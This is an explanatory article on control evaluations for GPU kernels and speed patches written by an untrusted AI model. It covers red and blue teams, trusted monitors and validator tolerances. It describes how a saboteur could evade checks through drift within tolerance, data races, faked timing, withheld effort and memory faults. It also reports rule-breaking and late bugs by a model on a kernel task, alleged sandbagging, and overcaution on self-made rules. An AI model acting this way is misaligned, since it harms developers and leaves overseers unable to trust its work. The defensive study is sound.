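# Control evaluations for performance-optimised code written by an untrusted AI model

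## What is a control evaluation, and why run one on code optimised for speed?

A control evaluation is an experiment that tests whether a set of safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the AI model working under them were trying to cause it. People or a second model act as the hostile model while the safeguards run as they would in real use, and the experimenters measure how much harm the safeguards fail to prevent. A company can run a control evaluation on any work it gives to an AI model, including performance optimisation, which means rewriting code that already gives the right answer so that it runs faster. That code is sometimes a whole program, but in AI development it is often a GPU kernel, a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor.

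### Teams, models and the two measurements

AI control is the field that designs such safeguards. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a research paper summary from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines a control evaluation as a game between two teams. A red team builds models that try to get past the controls and cause harm, and a blue team designs the monitoring and other protections meant to stop them. If even the adversarial models cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has empirical support for claiming that the real deployment is safe.

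A control evaluation involves an untrusted model and a trusted model. The untrusted model is the capable one that does the work, and evaluators assume that it may be working against its overseers. The trusted model is usually weaker, and its overseers are confident that it is not working against them. It often serves as a monitor, reading what the untrusted model submits and rating how suspicious it looks, though a person can also do this. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists this pairing of people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" among the open research frontiers. It also notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI systems either. Calling a model "trusted" is therefore a judgement that could be wrong.

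A simple control setup for fast code would start with a reference implementation, a slow, readable version that defines what the code should compute. The untrusted model submits a faster replacement, called the candidate. An automatic validator compares the candidate's results with the reference's, and a monitor reads the candidate's source code. If either flags a problem, the system uses the reference instead and loses the speedup.

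The experimenters measure both how much harm gets through and how much useful work survives, because it is easy to do perfectly on either one alone. A blue team could block all sabotage by rejecting every candidate, but it would gain no speed. If it accepted every candidate, it would keep all the speed gains and let all the sabotage through. UK AISI therefore describes the aim of protocol design as the best balance between usefulness and safety.

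When the goal is speed, wrongly rejecting even a small share of the optimised code can greatly reduce the overall speedup. Suppose ten kernels each take one second in their reference form, and the untrusted model makes each of them 100 times faster. If the monitor accepts all ten, the total running time falls from ten seconds to 0.1 seconds. If it wrongly rejects one, that kernel still takes a full second, so the total is 9 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.09 seconds and the overall speedup drops from 100-fold to about 9-fold. A false-reject rate of ten per cent might be tolerable in other kinds of programming, but here it removes most of the benefit.

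Suppose a test suite misses 20 per cent of sabotaged candidates and a monitor also misses 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, 4 per cent of sabotaged candidates get past both, but if they miss the same defects, 20 per cent do. Scoring each safeguard separately does not show which case applies, and an adversary has a strong incentive to look for defects that both miss. Singapore AISI mentions, as one line of oversight research, combining several control strategies and trying to quantify the probability that they succeed together. A control evaluation is a direct way to estimate that probability.

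### How this differs from an alignment test

An alignment test asks what a model wants, or at least how it tends to behave when it has a choice. A control evaluation asks what the model could get away with. One can write the risk roughly as a product:

expected harm = P(the model attempts sabotage) × P(the attempt gets through) × damage done

Alignment tests bear on the first factor and control evaluations on the second.

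Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the two separate. It first asks whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 might hold dangerous goals, without relying on deployment safeguards. It considers monitoring and security controls later, as mitigations. The alignment part needs an additional premise, because a model with dangerous goals could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic therefore also argues that Opus 4.6 cannot undermine the assessment, partly because the model is not reliable enough on complex tasks. That premise is getting harder to defend. Singapore AISI reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and that this makes the results less trustworthy.

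A control evaluation doesn't need that premise, because it assumes bad intent. It depends instead on the quality of the red team. If the real model could think of a better attack than the red team did, the measured harm is too low. UK AISI's paper says that earlier control research guarded against the best attack strategies known to humans, that models are unlikely to attack that well soon, and that developers can use what they know of a model's limits to build cheaper protections. But the institute considers existing control methods insufficient for systems that are vastly better at scheming than humans.

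A control evaluation is worth running even if the model is probably well behaved. In February 2026, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the test report published with a new model) raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from very low to low, citing added uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. So the developer with the most inside knowledge of these models does not treat the chance of misbehaviour as zero.

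Anthropic's Risk Report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. This definition includes inadvertent harm, but control research is mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage, whether a planted defect or intentional underperformance. The report gives writing "a large amount of critical code" as an example of how a model could get the opportunity for sabotage. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely where models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review and rework everything they produce, but highly plausible where models do significant technical work with very little oversight, depending on their goals and on the monitoring. Work on optimised code can move from the first situation towards the second without anyone deciding that it should,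 because people may review the code without being able to follow it.

### What a GPU kernel is, and what optimisation does to it

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units. A kernel is written as the instructions for a single thread, which executes them in sequence, and the GPU runs many such threads on different pieces of the data. Threads are grouped into blocks. All threads can access the GPU's main memory, which is large but comparatively slow, and the threads in each block also have a small, fast shared memory. Because threads in a block can progress at different rates, the programmer can insert a barrier, an instruction at which each thread waits until every other thread in the block has reached it.

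Matrix multiplication is the standard example. To multiply two square matrices A and B with n rows and columns, one computes each entry of the result C as

C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,n]·B[n,j]

The naive kernel uses one thread to compute each entry. The thread multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds up the products. The code is a few lines long and looks like the formula, but it repeats many reads. Each thread reads 2n numbers, so the n² threads together make 2n³ reads, although the two matrices hold only 2n² numbers. For n = 4,096, that is about 137 billion reads of 34 million numbers. Hardware caches serve some of the repeated reads, but the arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting for data.

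Tiling reduces this waste. Each block of 32 × 32 threads computes a 32 × 32 patch of C. The threads jointly copy one 32 × 32 tile of A and one of B into shared memory, each thread fetching one number from each matrix, and wait at a barrier until both tiles are complete. Each thread then does 32 multiplications and additions using the numbers in shared memory, and waits at a second barrier so that no thread overwrites a tile that another is still reading. The block repeats this for 128 pairs of tiles. Reads from main memory drop by a factor of 32, to about 4.3 billion. The formula is the same, but the code now contains two levels of index arithmetic, special handling for matrices whose size is not a multiple of 32, and two barriers. Most of the code would look the same if either barrier were missing, but the kernel would have a data race, meaning that the answer depends on which thread gets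 to the memory first, though it might still be right on most runs.

Fusion merges several kernels into one. A neural network commonly multiplies matrices, adds a constant to each column and then replaces negative values with zero. If three separate kernels do this, each writes n² results to main memory, and the second and third must also read the previous kernel's results. A fused kernel does the addition and the replacement while each value is still in the thread's own registers, which saves 4n² memory transfers. The intermediate results are never written to main memory, so a checker cannot compare them with expected values. More ambitious fusions also change the algorithm. For example, a calculation that must divide by the sum of a whole row can process the row in pieces and correct a running total as it goes, which makes the code look very different from the textbook definition.

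Lower precision stores numbers in fewer bits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the 16-bit "half" format keeps about three. Halving the bits halves the memory traffic, and modern GPUs have dedicated circuits that multiply low-precision matrices much faster. However, lower precision also means more rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In half precision, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Programmers reduce the effect by keeping running sums in a wider format, but tiling and fusion both reorder additions, so a correct candidate will usually still differ slightly from its reference. The validator therefore has to allow some numerical difference, called the tolerance, which leaves room for some wrong answers to pass.

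A production kernel combines all three techniques, often with instructions specific to one generation of chip. To judge it, a reader has to consider every order in which the threads might run and know things the source does not show, such as the sizes and memory layout of the matrices.

### Why the work goes to AI models

Training a large AI model and running it for users both consist largely of a few operations, mainly matrix multiplication, repeated an enormous number of times. If one kernel accounts for half of the running time, a version that takes 10 per cent less time cuts the whole computing bill by about 5 per cent. Few people can write such kernels, and they work slowly. The result is also easy to score automatically, by running both versions and dividing the old time by the new one, and the model can then try again. This makes the task very well suited to AI models, but it also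 invites reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting the scoring.

Anthropic has used a kernel task of this kind to judge how far its models could speed up AI research. It estimates that a 4-fold speedup on the task represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about forty. The pass mark was 100-fold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a best result of 427-fold. The model reached it with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts. With the company's standard scaffold, the best result was 190-fold. Figures that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 show that newer models had closed that gap without the experimental scaffold.

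| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup on the kernel task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | standard | 372× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | standard | 431× |

The series may end there, since Anthropic did not run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 in September. It skipped them because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of the tasks.

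These are the best results from repeated attempts at one in-house task, and the conversion into hours is Anthropic's own estimate. They are good evidence that models do expert-level work here, but they do not establish that a model can improve any given production kernel by a factor of 400. The same model's best score rose from 190 to 427 when the software around it changed. A control evaluation whose red team runs the untrusted model in a plain setup may therefore seriously underrate the adversary, and one that relies on humans to write sabotaged kernels by hand may underrate it further.

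High scores also came with behaviour that should worry a validator. Anthropic found that on two subtasks of a kernel optimisation evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently submitted solutions that the rules explicitly disallowed. Staff had noticed the same problem in its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by reading transcripts; an automated comparison by a Claude model found it in Opus 4.6. The analysis also found that Opus 4.6 kept optimising after it had a working solution and introduced bugs late on. These findings are not evidence of sabotage, but they show that rule-breaking and defects already occur in this work without hostile intent, so a saboteur's defect could be mistaken for one of them.

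Kernel optimisation is therefore unusually well suited to a control evaluation, because the reference defines the correct output, the fallback is always available, and usefulness can be measured numerically. There appears to be no published control experiment in which the untrusted model's job is to make GPU kernels faster. Some of the necessary tooling exists in ControlArena, UK AISI's growing suite of realistic environments for developing and testing control protocols. The closest evidence comes from research on verifying AI-written kernels, most of which concerns honest mistakes and reward hacking, where no one deliberately chooses a defect that the checker is likely to miss.

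## What could sabotage of optimised code break, and how does this differ from a planted backdoor?

A saboteur chooses which defect to leave in the code, so a blue team has to consider everything that could be wrong with a candidate. A sabotaged kernel could give wrong answers, damage memory that other code is using, give different results on different runs, or run slower than it needs to. Engineers know all these faults from ordinary bugs.

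### Seven properties that can fail

| Property | What it requires | An ordinary bug that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Right values | The candidate computes the same function as the reference on every permitted input | The last rows of a matrix come out wrong when its size is not a multiple of the tile size |
| Numerical accuracy | Rounding error stays within a bound the application can bear | A running sum uses 16 bits where it needs 32 |
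| Memory safety | The code reads and writes only inside its own arrays | An index runs past the end of an array |
| Freedom from data races | The result does not depend on which thread reaches the memory first | The programmer forgot a barrier |
| No outside effects | The code changes nothing except its declared outputs | The code overwrites an input that a later step still needs |
| Honest timing | The measured time covers all the work | The clock stops before the GPU has finished |
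| Honest effort | The code is about as fast as the model could make it | The programmer overlooked a faster memory layout |

It is hard to guarantee that optimised code returns the right values on every permitted input. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, and if each can be anything from 1 to 4,096, there are about 69 billion combinations of sizes, even before counting the possible values in the matrices. Developers tune and test on a few of them. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) proposes a language for specifying what a kernel must compute, and observes that matrix kernels in AMD's software give correct results at the sizes used for benchmarks and less predictable results at other sizes. Training mostly uses sizes fixed in advance, so a defect that depends on size would affect either nearly every step or none. When a company serves a model to users, the input length changes with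 each request, so the same defect could spoil answers about long documents while leaving answers to short questions unharmed. Users would probably blame the model rather than the code.

Code can lose numerical accuracy without producing any plainly wrong answer, and even unintended rounding differences have visible effects. Yuan and colleagues, whose measurements Veit cites, tested a small reasoning model on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using twelve setups that differed only in the type and number of GPUs and in how many problems the system processed together. The model's accuracy varied by about 9 per cent. Its outputs diverged on 96.6 per cent of the problems in a common 16-bit format, against 2.2 per cent in 32-bit. Nobody had introduced a fault, so a drop of a few points on a benchmark is weak evidence of sabotage. In training, rounding errors can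 distort the gradients, the numbers that determine how each step adjusts the model. The model may then learn more slowly, or the run may fail after weeks of paid computing.

Memory faults can be just as hard to notice. Wen and colleagues, whom Veit also cites, ran nearly 88,000 variants of real AI models on five makes of chip. About 1,700 out-of-range accesses that raised an error on Nvidia and Intel hardware raised none on AMD's. Serving systems process many users' requests together, so a stray read could put one person's data into another's answer. A stray write could alter the model's weights in memory and affect every answer until someone reloads them. Attackers also exploit memory faults to take over programs.

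A data race makes results unrepeatable, and engineers have trouble finding the cause of a failure they cannot repeat. Some variation between runs is normal on GPUs even without a race, because threads may add their numbers in a different order each time. In one experiment that Veit describes, all 1,000 neural networks trained this way ended up with different weights, although the graphs of their training progress looked the same. Programmers can often remove the variation, but this can slow the code. For one widely used attention kernel, it reduced training throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. Most teams therefore accept some variation, so a defender cannot treat it as a sign of a fault.

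The kernel can generally reach only the GPU's memory, but a candidate normally also contains ordinary code that prepares the data and launches the kernel. That code runs with all the permissions of the surrounding program, which on a training cluster may include reading the model's weights, writing to shared storage and opening network connections. Effects outside the computation are the most dangerous a candidate could have, but they are among the easier things to forbid because honest optimisation needs little of this access.

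Sabotage that only falsifies timing measurements leaves every output correct. Suppose a kernel accounts for half the running time of a 60-day training job, and a candidate replacement appears to run twice as fast but is actually no faster. Planners will expect the job to take 45 days, but it will still take 60. Developers also choose between model designs partly by how fast they run, so a false measurement could lead them to build the worse one.

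Withheld effort is even harder to detect, because the code contains no error. A model that could make a kernel four times as fast might deliver one that is only twice as fast, which would still look like a success. The reference implementation defines the correct output but not the best achievable speed, so the loss goes unnoticed until another model or a human expert writes a faster version.

### Which of these harms matter most

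Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes eight "pathways" by which a model's actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. It also estimates how often a model would have to misbehave on each pathway and how difficult the hardest step would be. Anthropic does not apply the pathways to kernels, but three of them have plausible counterparts in kernel code.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Plausible form in optimised code |
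|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on safety research | Frequent but simple | Withheld speed; many small bugs |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare but complex | A numerical defect that changes the result of an important experiment |
| Backdoors that help later misaligned models | Rare but complex | A memory fault or outside effect that weakens security |

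Outside effects and exploitable memory faults should rank first because they could contribute to irreversible harm. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls monitoring after the event unsuitable for unrecoverable actions. Its August 2026 risk report accordingly argues the case for reversible and irreversible threats separately. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post explaining the August report, gives the two main irreversible cases: a model copying itself to outside computers, and a model running undetected inside the company. Code that runs with a training cluster's permissions might bring about either one, whereas bad arithmetic does not.

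Sabotage could also corrupt experiments. If a numerical defect lowered the scores of the better of two safety monitors, researchers could deploy the worse one. Anthropic thinks staff could reverse most harms of this kind if they caught them reasonably quickly. It also thinks catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others.

A single defect in a shared, optimised kernel could affect every experiment that calls it, so one submission could cause widespread harm that would otherwise take frequent misbehaviour. But the kernel receives arrays of numbers with no label to show whether they belong to a safety experiment. A defect would therefore normally damage commercial work too, giving many more people a reason to investigate.

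Developers save copies of a model during a large training run, so they can undo the effects of faulty values by returning to a copy from before the fault. If a bad kernel enters on day 10 and someone finds it on day 40, the company loses up to 30 days of computing. When a model is serving users, engineers can replace a bad kernel within minutes, but they cannot take back answers that users have already acted on.

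Deliberately slow code does the least damage each time, but the safeguards against it are also the weakest. Anthropic lists "writing needlessly inefficient code" among its examples of sandbagging and expects monitoring to help little, because a model may hold back without writing down any reasoning about doing so. The company relied instead on evidence that the model probably isn't inclined to sandbag. It considered this strong reassurance for Opus 4.6 in February but only moderate reassurance for Mythos Preview in April. For both models, it judged that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard.

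Anthropic argues that training on coding tasks with checkable results works against sandbagging on those tasks. This argument should be stronger for kernel work than for safety research, where Anthropic treats it as weak, because a kernel's speed is easy to check.

### How the defender's position differs from a backdoor test

Much control research on code has given the untrusted model self-contained programming problems, described in words and accompanied by tests, rather than code to optimise. When the model acts as the adversary, it may submit a backdoored program, which passes the tests but goes badly wrong on a rare input called the trigger. A saboteur could also put a trigger in an optimised kernel, but would have other options too, and the defender's options would also be different.

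The blue team gains most from having the slow reference code. In the usual test, a blue team that invents a new input needs a second, trustworthy solution to know the right output. With a reference, it can find the right output for any permitted input just by running the slow code. It can test as many inputs as its compute allows, and after deployment it can rerun a sample of real inputs through the reference. These checks are most useful against defects that show up often and much less useful against a rare trigger. How many defects real validators miss has to be measured. The blue team can also try to prove that the optimised code is equivalent to the reference, though a proof covers only the modelled aspects of the hardware and the program.

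Rejecting a candidate also does less harm. If the blue team rejects a kernel, the system falls back on the reference, whereas rejecting the solution to an ordinary programming problem leaves the problem unsolved or hands it to the weaker trusted model. The blue team can therefore reject kernels on much weaker suspicion, as long as the lost speed doesn't defeat the purpose of the work. It can also ban file and network access. This would stop few legitimate kernels, since a kernel only turns some arrays into other arrays, but many ordinary programs need both.

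Despite these gains, sabotage is harder for a monitor to spot in optimised code. An unexplained special case stands out in a short program for a textbook problem, but even an honest kernel contains many, such as separate code for particular sizes, constants fitted to one chip, and data in an order that makes sense only to someone who knows how the memory hardware works. A monitor that flagged everything strange would therefore flag most of the honest work. Comparing the candidate with the reference line by line does not help much either, because the model has rewritten nearly all of the code.

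The tolerance creates a further opening for the saboteur. In the usual test an output is either right or wrong, but within a tolerance damage can build up gradually, with no trigger at all. Suppose a network has 80 layers, and a kernel makes each layer's result 0.1 per cent too large, well within a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. If the errors all point the same way, they multiply:

1.001⁸⁰ ≈ 1.083

If a kernel makes the output of each of 80 layers 0.1 per cent too large, the final result is about 8 per cent too large. If a second kernel made errors of the same size but in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical final error would be about √80 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9 per cent. A validator that checks only the size of the error in one layer would accept both kernels. Real networks rescale their values between layers, which removes a uniform error like the first kernel's but not every kind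 of systematic error.

Often nobody has properly stated the tolerance. Veit shows that "this kernel supports FP8" (an 8-bit number format) fits at least four designs, and the results of any two differ by about 1 per cent or more. The bound should come from the precision of the number format, the sensitivity of the operation to small changes, and the error that the application can tolerate. Veit points out that using an existing kernel's measured error as the limit would be circular. For one 8-bit attention kernel, Veit arrives at a bound of 0.5 per cent. A blue team needs such a bound before it can run a control evaluation, because otherwise it cannot decide which candidates are defective and so cannot measure harm.

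Veit also asks that every specification come with a known bad example, which is a kernel that passes basic functional tests but breaks the written requirement. One such kernel computes an intermediate step of attention in 16 bits where the specification calls for 32. It passes quick spot checks but fails when the intermediate values are large. An engineer in a hurry could easily write it, so a saboteur's version would attract little notice.

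An untrusted model that writes optimised code can attack the speed measurement as well as the code's correctness. Backdoor tests usually measure usefulness by whether the program solves the problem, whereas performance tests measure it by timing the program, and the model's code may be able to interfere with the timing while it runs. If experimenters trust the reported time, a model that fakes speedups will make the safeguards as a whole look more useful than they are. A control evaluation on kernels therefore has to count faked speedups as failures, even when all the outputs are correct.

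The defender can more easily handle defects that cause large or frequent errors, because comparison with the reference exposes them and rejecting the code loses little. The saboteur gains most from damage that is small, statistical or limited to speed, which the usual backdoor test barely covers. Safeguards that did well against backdoors could do badly here, or the reverse, so results from one setting do not carry over to the other.

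### When reward hacking and sabotage leave the same code

Reward hacking aims for a good score whether or not the code works, while sabotage aims to cause harm and needs a good score only to get the code accepted. Both can produce identical code. For example, a candidate might do the full calculation for the matrix sizes in the test suite and skip part of it for all other sizes. The model may have found that this shortcut raises its measured speed, may have intended to cause wrong answers in production, or may have misunderstood which sizes the kernel had to support.

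Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk left out "test-hardcoding", which means writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem, and classed it as a broader kind of misalignment. Anthropic's August 2026 report defines misalignment as a property of the computation a model performs, whether or not anyone can observe it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads this definition as excluding honest mistakes. On this view, a reviewer cannot establish sabotage by examining the code alone.

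Whether a defect was intended hardly matters when deciding whether to accept a kernel, because a wrong answer does the same damage whatever caused it. thezvi criticises Anthropic's threat model for concentrating on intentional harm, and points to recent failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where much of the harm was incidental. The criticism applies to optimised code because accidental defects are common there, so a validator should be judged on all the defects it lets through.

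The difference strongly affects what happens after a detection. Anthropic expects that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to withdraw a model from important work or watch it much more closely. A backdoor with a deliberate trigger would be hard to explain away, but a missing barrier would look like an ordinary bug, and a busy engineer would fix it and move on. A blue team that catches one sabotaged kernel in five may therefore get much less protection than Anthropic's reasoning implies, because it can catch the defect without learning that the model sabotaged the code.

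Evaluators can narrow the possibilities further by closing the loophole in the scoring, which should make a reward hack disappear. A defect that persists when it doesn't improve the score, or even slows the code, needs a different explanation, though that could still be incompetence. Evaluators can also compare the model's error rate on sensitive work with its error rate on similar work where it has no reason to cheat. This takes many samples and some care, because hardware also produces silent errors. According to Veit, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to such errors.

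Reward hacking can be harmful even when it is not sabotage. Anthropic names it as the main foreseeable way that dangerous goals could emerge in the near future, because a model that learns to cheat on complex training tasks might generalise to worse behaviour. Training on kernel tasks would reward cheating if the validator could be fooled.

A public dispute in November 2026 showed how hard it is to tell from finished code whether a model sabotaged it. Several developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that one of them, who posts as Astropulse, had a Google model audit his code. He said that removing Claude's changes made his models run 1.6 times faster. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He suspected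 that many of the cases involved "overcaution", meaning that on long tasks the model sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up. He also admitted that the company had secretly limited some AI research on Claude Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this a mistake.

Another innocent explanation for slow code was that Anthropic had openly limited the training of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, to keep its skill at optimising kernels at about the level of the earlier Opus 5.5 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude als Saboteur?*). Cornelißen found no independent investigation of the accusations, and some of the evidence came from a competitor's model acting as judge, which is too little to support a charge of sabotage. But a user with a slow kernel could not have told from the code whether the cause was a mistake, overcaution, a limit set by the developer or deliberate underperformance. A 1.6-fold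 difference in speed is consistent with all four.

### Speed patches to whole programs

AI models also speed up whole programs, such as databases, compilers and compression tools. The reference is then the old version of the program, which is a worse reference than the short, readable definition of a kernel. The old version has bugs, and a good patch may legitimately change some of its behaviour, such as the order in which it returns results. Programs also read clocks, files and network messages, so two correct versions can behave differently on what looks like the same input.

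In practice the existing test suite is often the only specification. Developers write tests for mistakes they have made or can imagine, and these tests seldom cover everything that users depend on. Many suites barely test how the program handles damaged input files or a full disk. These gaps matter particularly for speed patches, which make a program faster by removing unnecessary work, because a safety check looks unnecessary on every input where nothing is wrong. If no test covers the check, a patch that removes it will pass the suite and make the program faster.

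In other ways, a speed patch is closer to the usual backdoor test than a kernel is, which both helps and hurts the blue team. A patch usually changes only part of the program, so a reviewer has less new code to read and can compare it with the old code. But a whole program may need access to files and the network, so the blue team cannot simply forbid that access. Reverting to the old version is easy on the first day but gets harder as other developers build on the patch.

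The best-known precedent for sabotage of this kind of software is a backdoor that a person using the name Jia Tan put into two releases of xz Utils in early 2024. xz Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining trust within the project and had become one of its maintainers. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the standard remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of a database when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the releases had reached most stable versions of Linux.

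Freund noticed the delay because he knew roughly how long a login should take and had no reason to expect that to change. Reviewers of optimised code lack such a baseline, because the code's running time is supposed to change. Suppose a candidate cuts a task from one second to 2.5 milliseconds, a 400-fold speedup, and hidden extra work then adds half a millisecond. The measured speedup is still an excellent 333-fold, and reviewers don't know that it should have been 400-fold. Timing is more informative for parts of a system that the patch should not affect, such as logins in the xz case.

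## How well do tests against a reference catch wrong results?

Most validators run the candidate and the reference on the same random inputs and check that each pair of output numbers matches within a tolerance. This catches bugs that spoil every output, but it often misses errors that are small compared with the tolerance or that appear only with certain input sizes or unusual values. It also rejects some correct code, because correct programs can round differently.

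### The standard check and its blind spots

For every number in the output, the standard check requires that

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed error, and the relative tolerance, rtol, allows an additional error proportional to the size of the reference value. If both are 10⁻⁴ and the reference value is 50, the candidate may be off by 0.0051. If the reference value is 0.00001, the candidate may still be off by about 0.0001, which is ten times the reference value.

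KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 machine-learning tasks, applies this check to a few random inputs, all of one shape (array dimensions). Its reference is the same operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) points out that developers also use such verdicts as the reward when training models to write kernels, so training can reward a model for exploiting any gap in the check (reward hacking).

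Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found a KernelBench task on which the check is nearly worthless. The task is Softmax, which turns a row of numbers x₁ … x_N into positive fractions that add up to one:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x_N))

A kernel that writes zero everywhere passes KernelBench's softmax test, because every correct output is smaller than the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The test matrix has 393,216 columns filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. Each exponential is therefore between 1 and 2.72, and the exponentials in a row sum to at least 393,216, so no output can exceed 2.72 / 393,216 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶. The average output is 1 / 393,216 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a fortieth of the tolerance.

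Three faulty kernels did pass. One lacked a barrier, which caused a data race, one skipped half of the output positions, and one stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct outputs are larger, the second and third kernels had errors of up to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, and would have failed at the same tolerance. *Measuring the Checker* describes a general pattern in which larger errors pass the check as a kernel combines more numbers into each output, until even an all-zero output passes.

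The same benchmark rejected a correct kernel. In another task, which multiplies a matrix by a vector, each output is the sum of about a million products. Martínez and Sorensen submitted the textbook kernel, which adds the products from left to right, and it failed because rounding made its output differ from the reference by up to 53.5. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so once the running total passes 262,144, neighbouring numbers are 1/32 apart and each addition can be off by up to 1/64. These errors add up over hundreds of thousands of additions.

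PyTorch adds the products in a different order. When Martínez and Sorensen switched their kernel to Kahan summation, which records the part lost to rounding in each addition and adds it back in the next, the difference fell to about 0.03. Rounding in the textbook kernel therefore probably caused nearly all of the difference. The textbook kernel computed the right function, but whether it was accurate enough depends on the application, and KernelBench does not specify one.

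Five AI-written matrix multiplications also failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³. They were written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. On recent Nvidia chips, Triton by default rounds 32-bit inputs to about three significant decimal digits before multiplying them. All five passed once Martínez and Sorensen turned that rounding off. A single tolerance for every task was therefore far too loose for Softmax and too strict for these multiplications.

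### Better references and more varied inputs

A validator can avoid some false alarms by computing the reference in higher precision. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library. For one output value, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit calculation gave about 0.00146491, but PyTorch's 16-bit reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24 per cent off. The standard check flagged the kernel as wrong, although the error was in the reference. With PyTorch's default tolerances, the check flagged 24 per cent of runs of correct Liger kernels.

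Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compared kernels' outputs with a 64-bit reference on inputs of varied shapes, whose dimensions included awkward values such as 1, 3 and 7 as well as 256. Sarkar tested 15 correct kernels and 9 faulty ones, some of them stand-ins that run on an ordinary processor, 30 times each per number format. This method caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones, whereas the fixed-shape check had accepted all 9 faulty kernels. After Sarkar added one more pair of kernels, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

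Whether a test catches a bug can depend on the input's shape, as with one of the Softmax bugs. A Triton kernel typically loads a row in blocks whose length is a power of two. If the row is shorter than the block, the programmer must fill the empty places with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct outputs are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4 each. A row of 256 values fills its block, so the bug has no effect. The kernel failed 0 of 10 cases on regular shapes and 6 of 10 on boundary shapes. It probably passed the other four because one extra zero hardly changes the sum when a row contains a large value.

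Sarkar planted all nine bugs, basing them on documented mistakes that language models make when writing kernels. The study therefore shows which kinds of mistake the fixed-shape check misses, but it does not estimate how often real models make them. Sarkar also did not design the bugs to escape the improved validator.

In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), Sarkar compared seven ways of choosing inputs, using ten planted bugs and sixteen correct kernels. Five of them show the trade-off:

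| Inputs | Faulty cases caught | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes only (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, some invalid or infinite values | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, extreme values of several kinds | 99% | 94% |

Boundary sizes catch some bugs more often than mixed sizes do, but they exposed a missing scale factor in an attention kernel in 25 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for mixed sizes. A validator should therefore use both.

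The false alarms in the last two rows occurred because Sarkar's validator treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returned NaN. NaN ("not a number") is the value computers use to mark an invalid result, such as zero divided by zero. A validator that compares the positions of NaNs in the two outputs would avoid these alarms and could still use extreme inputs. However, *Measuring the Checker* finds that, beyond a certain point, extreme inputs make correct kernels fail through ordinary rounding.

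### How many wrong kernels pass in practice

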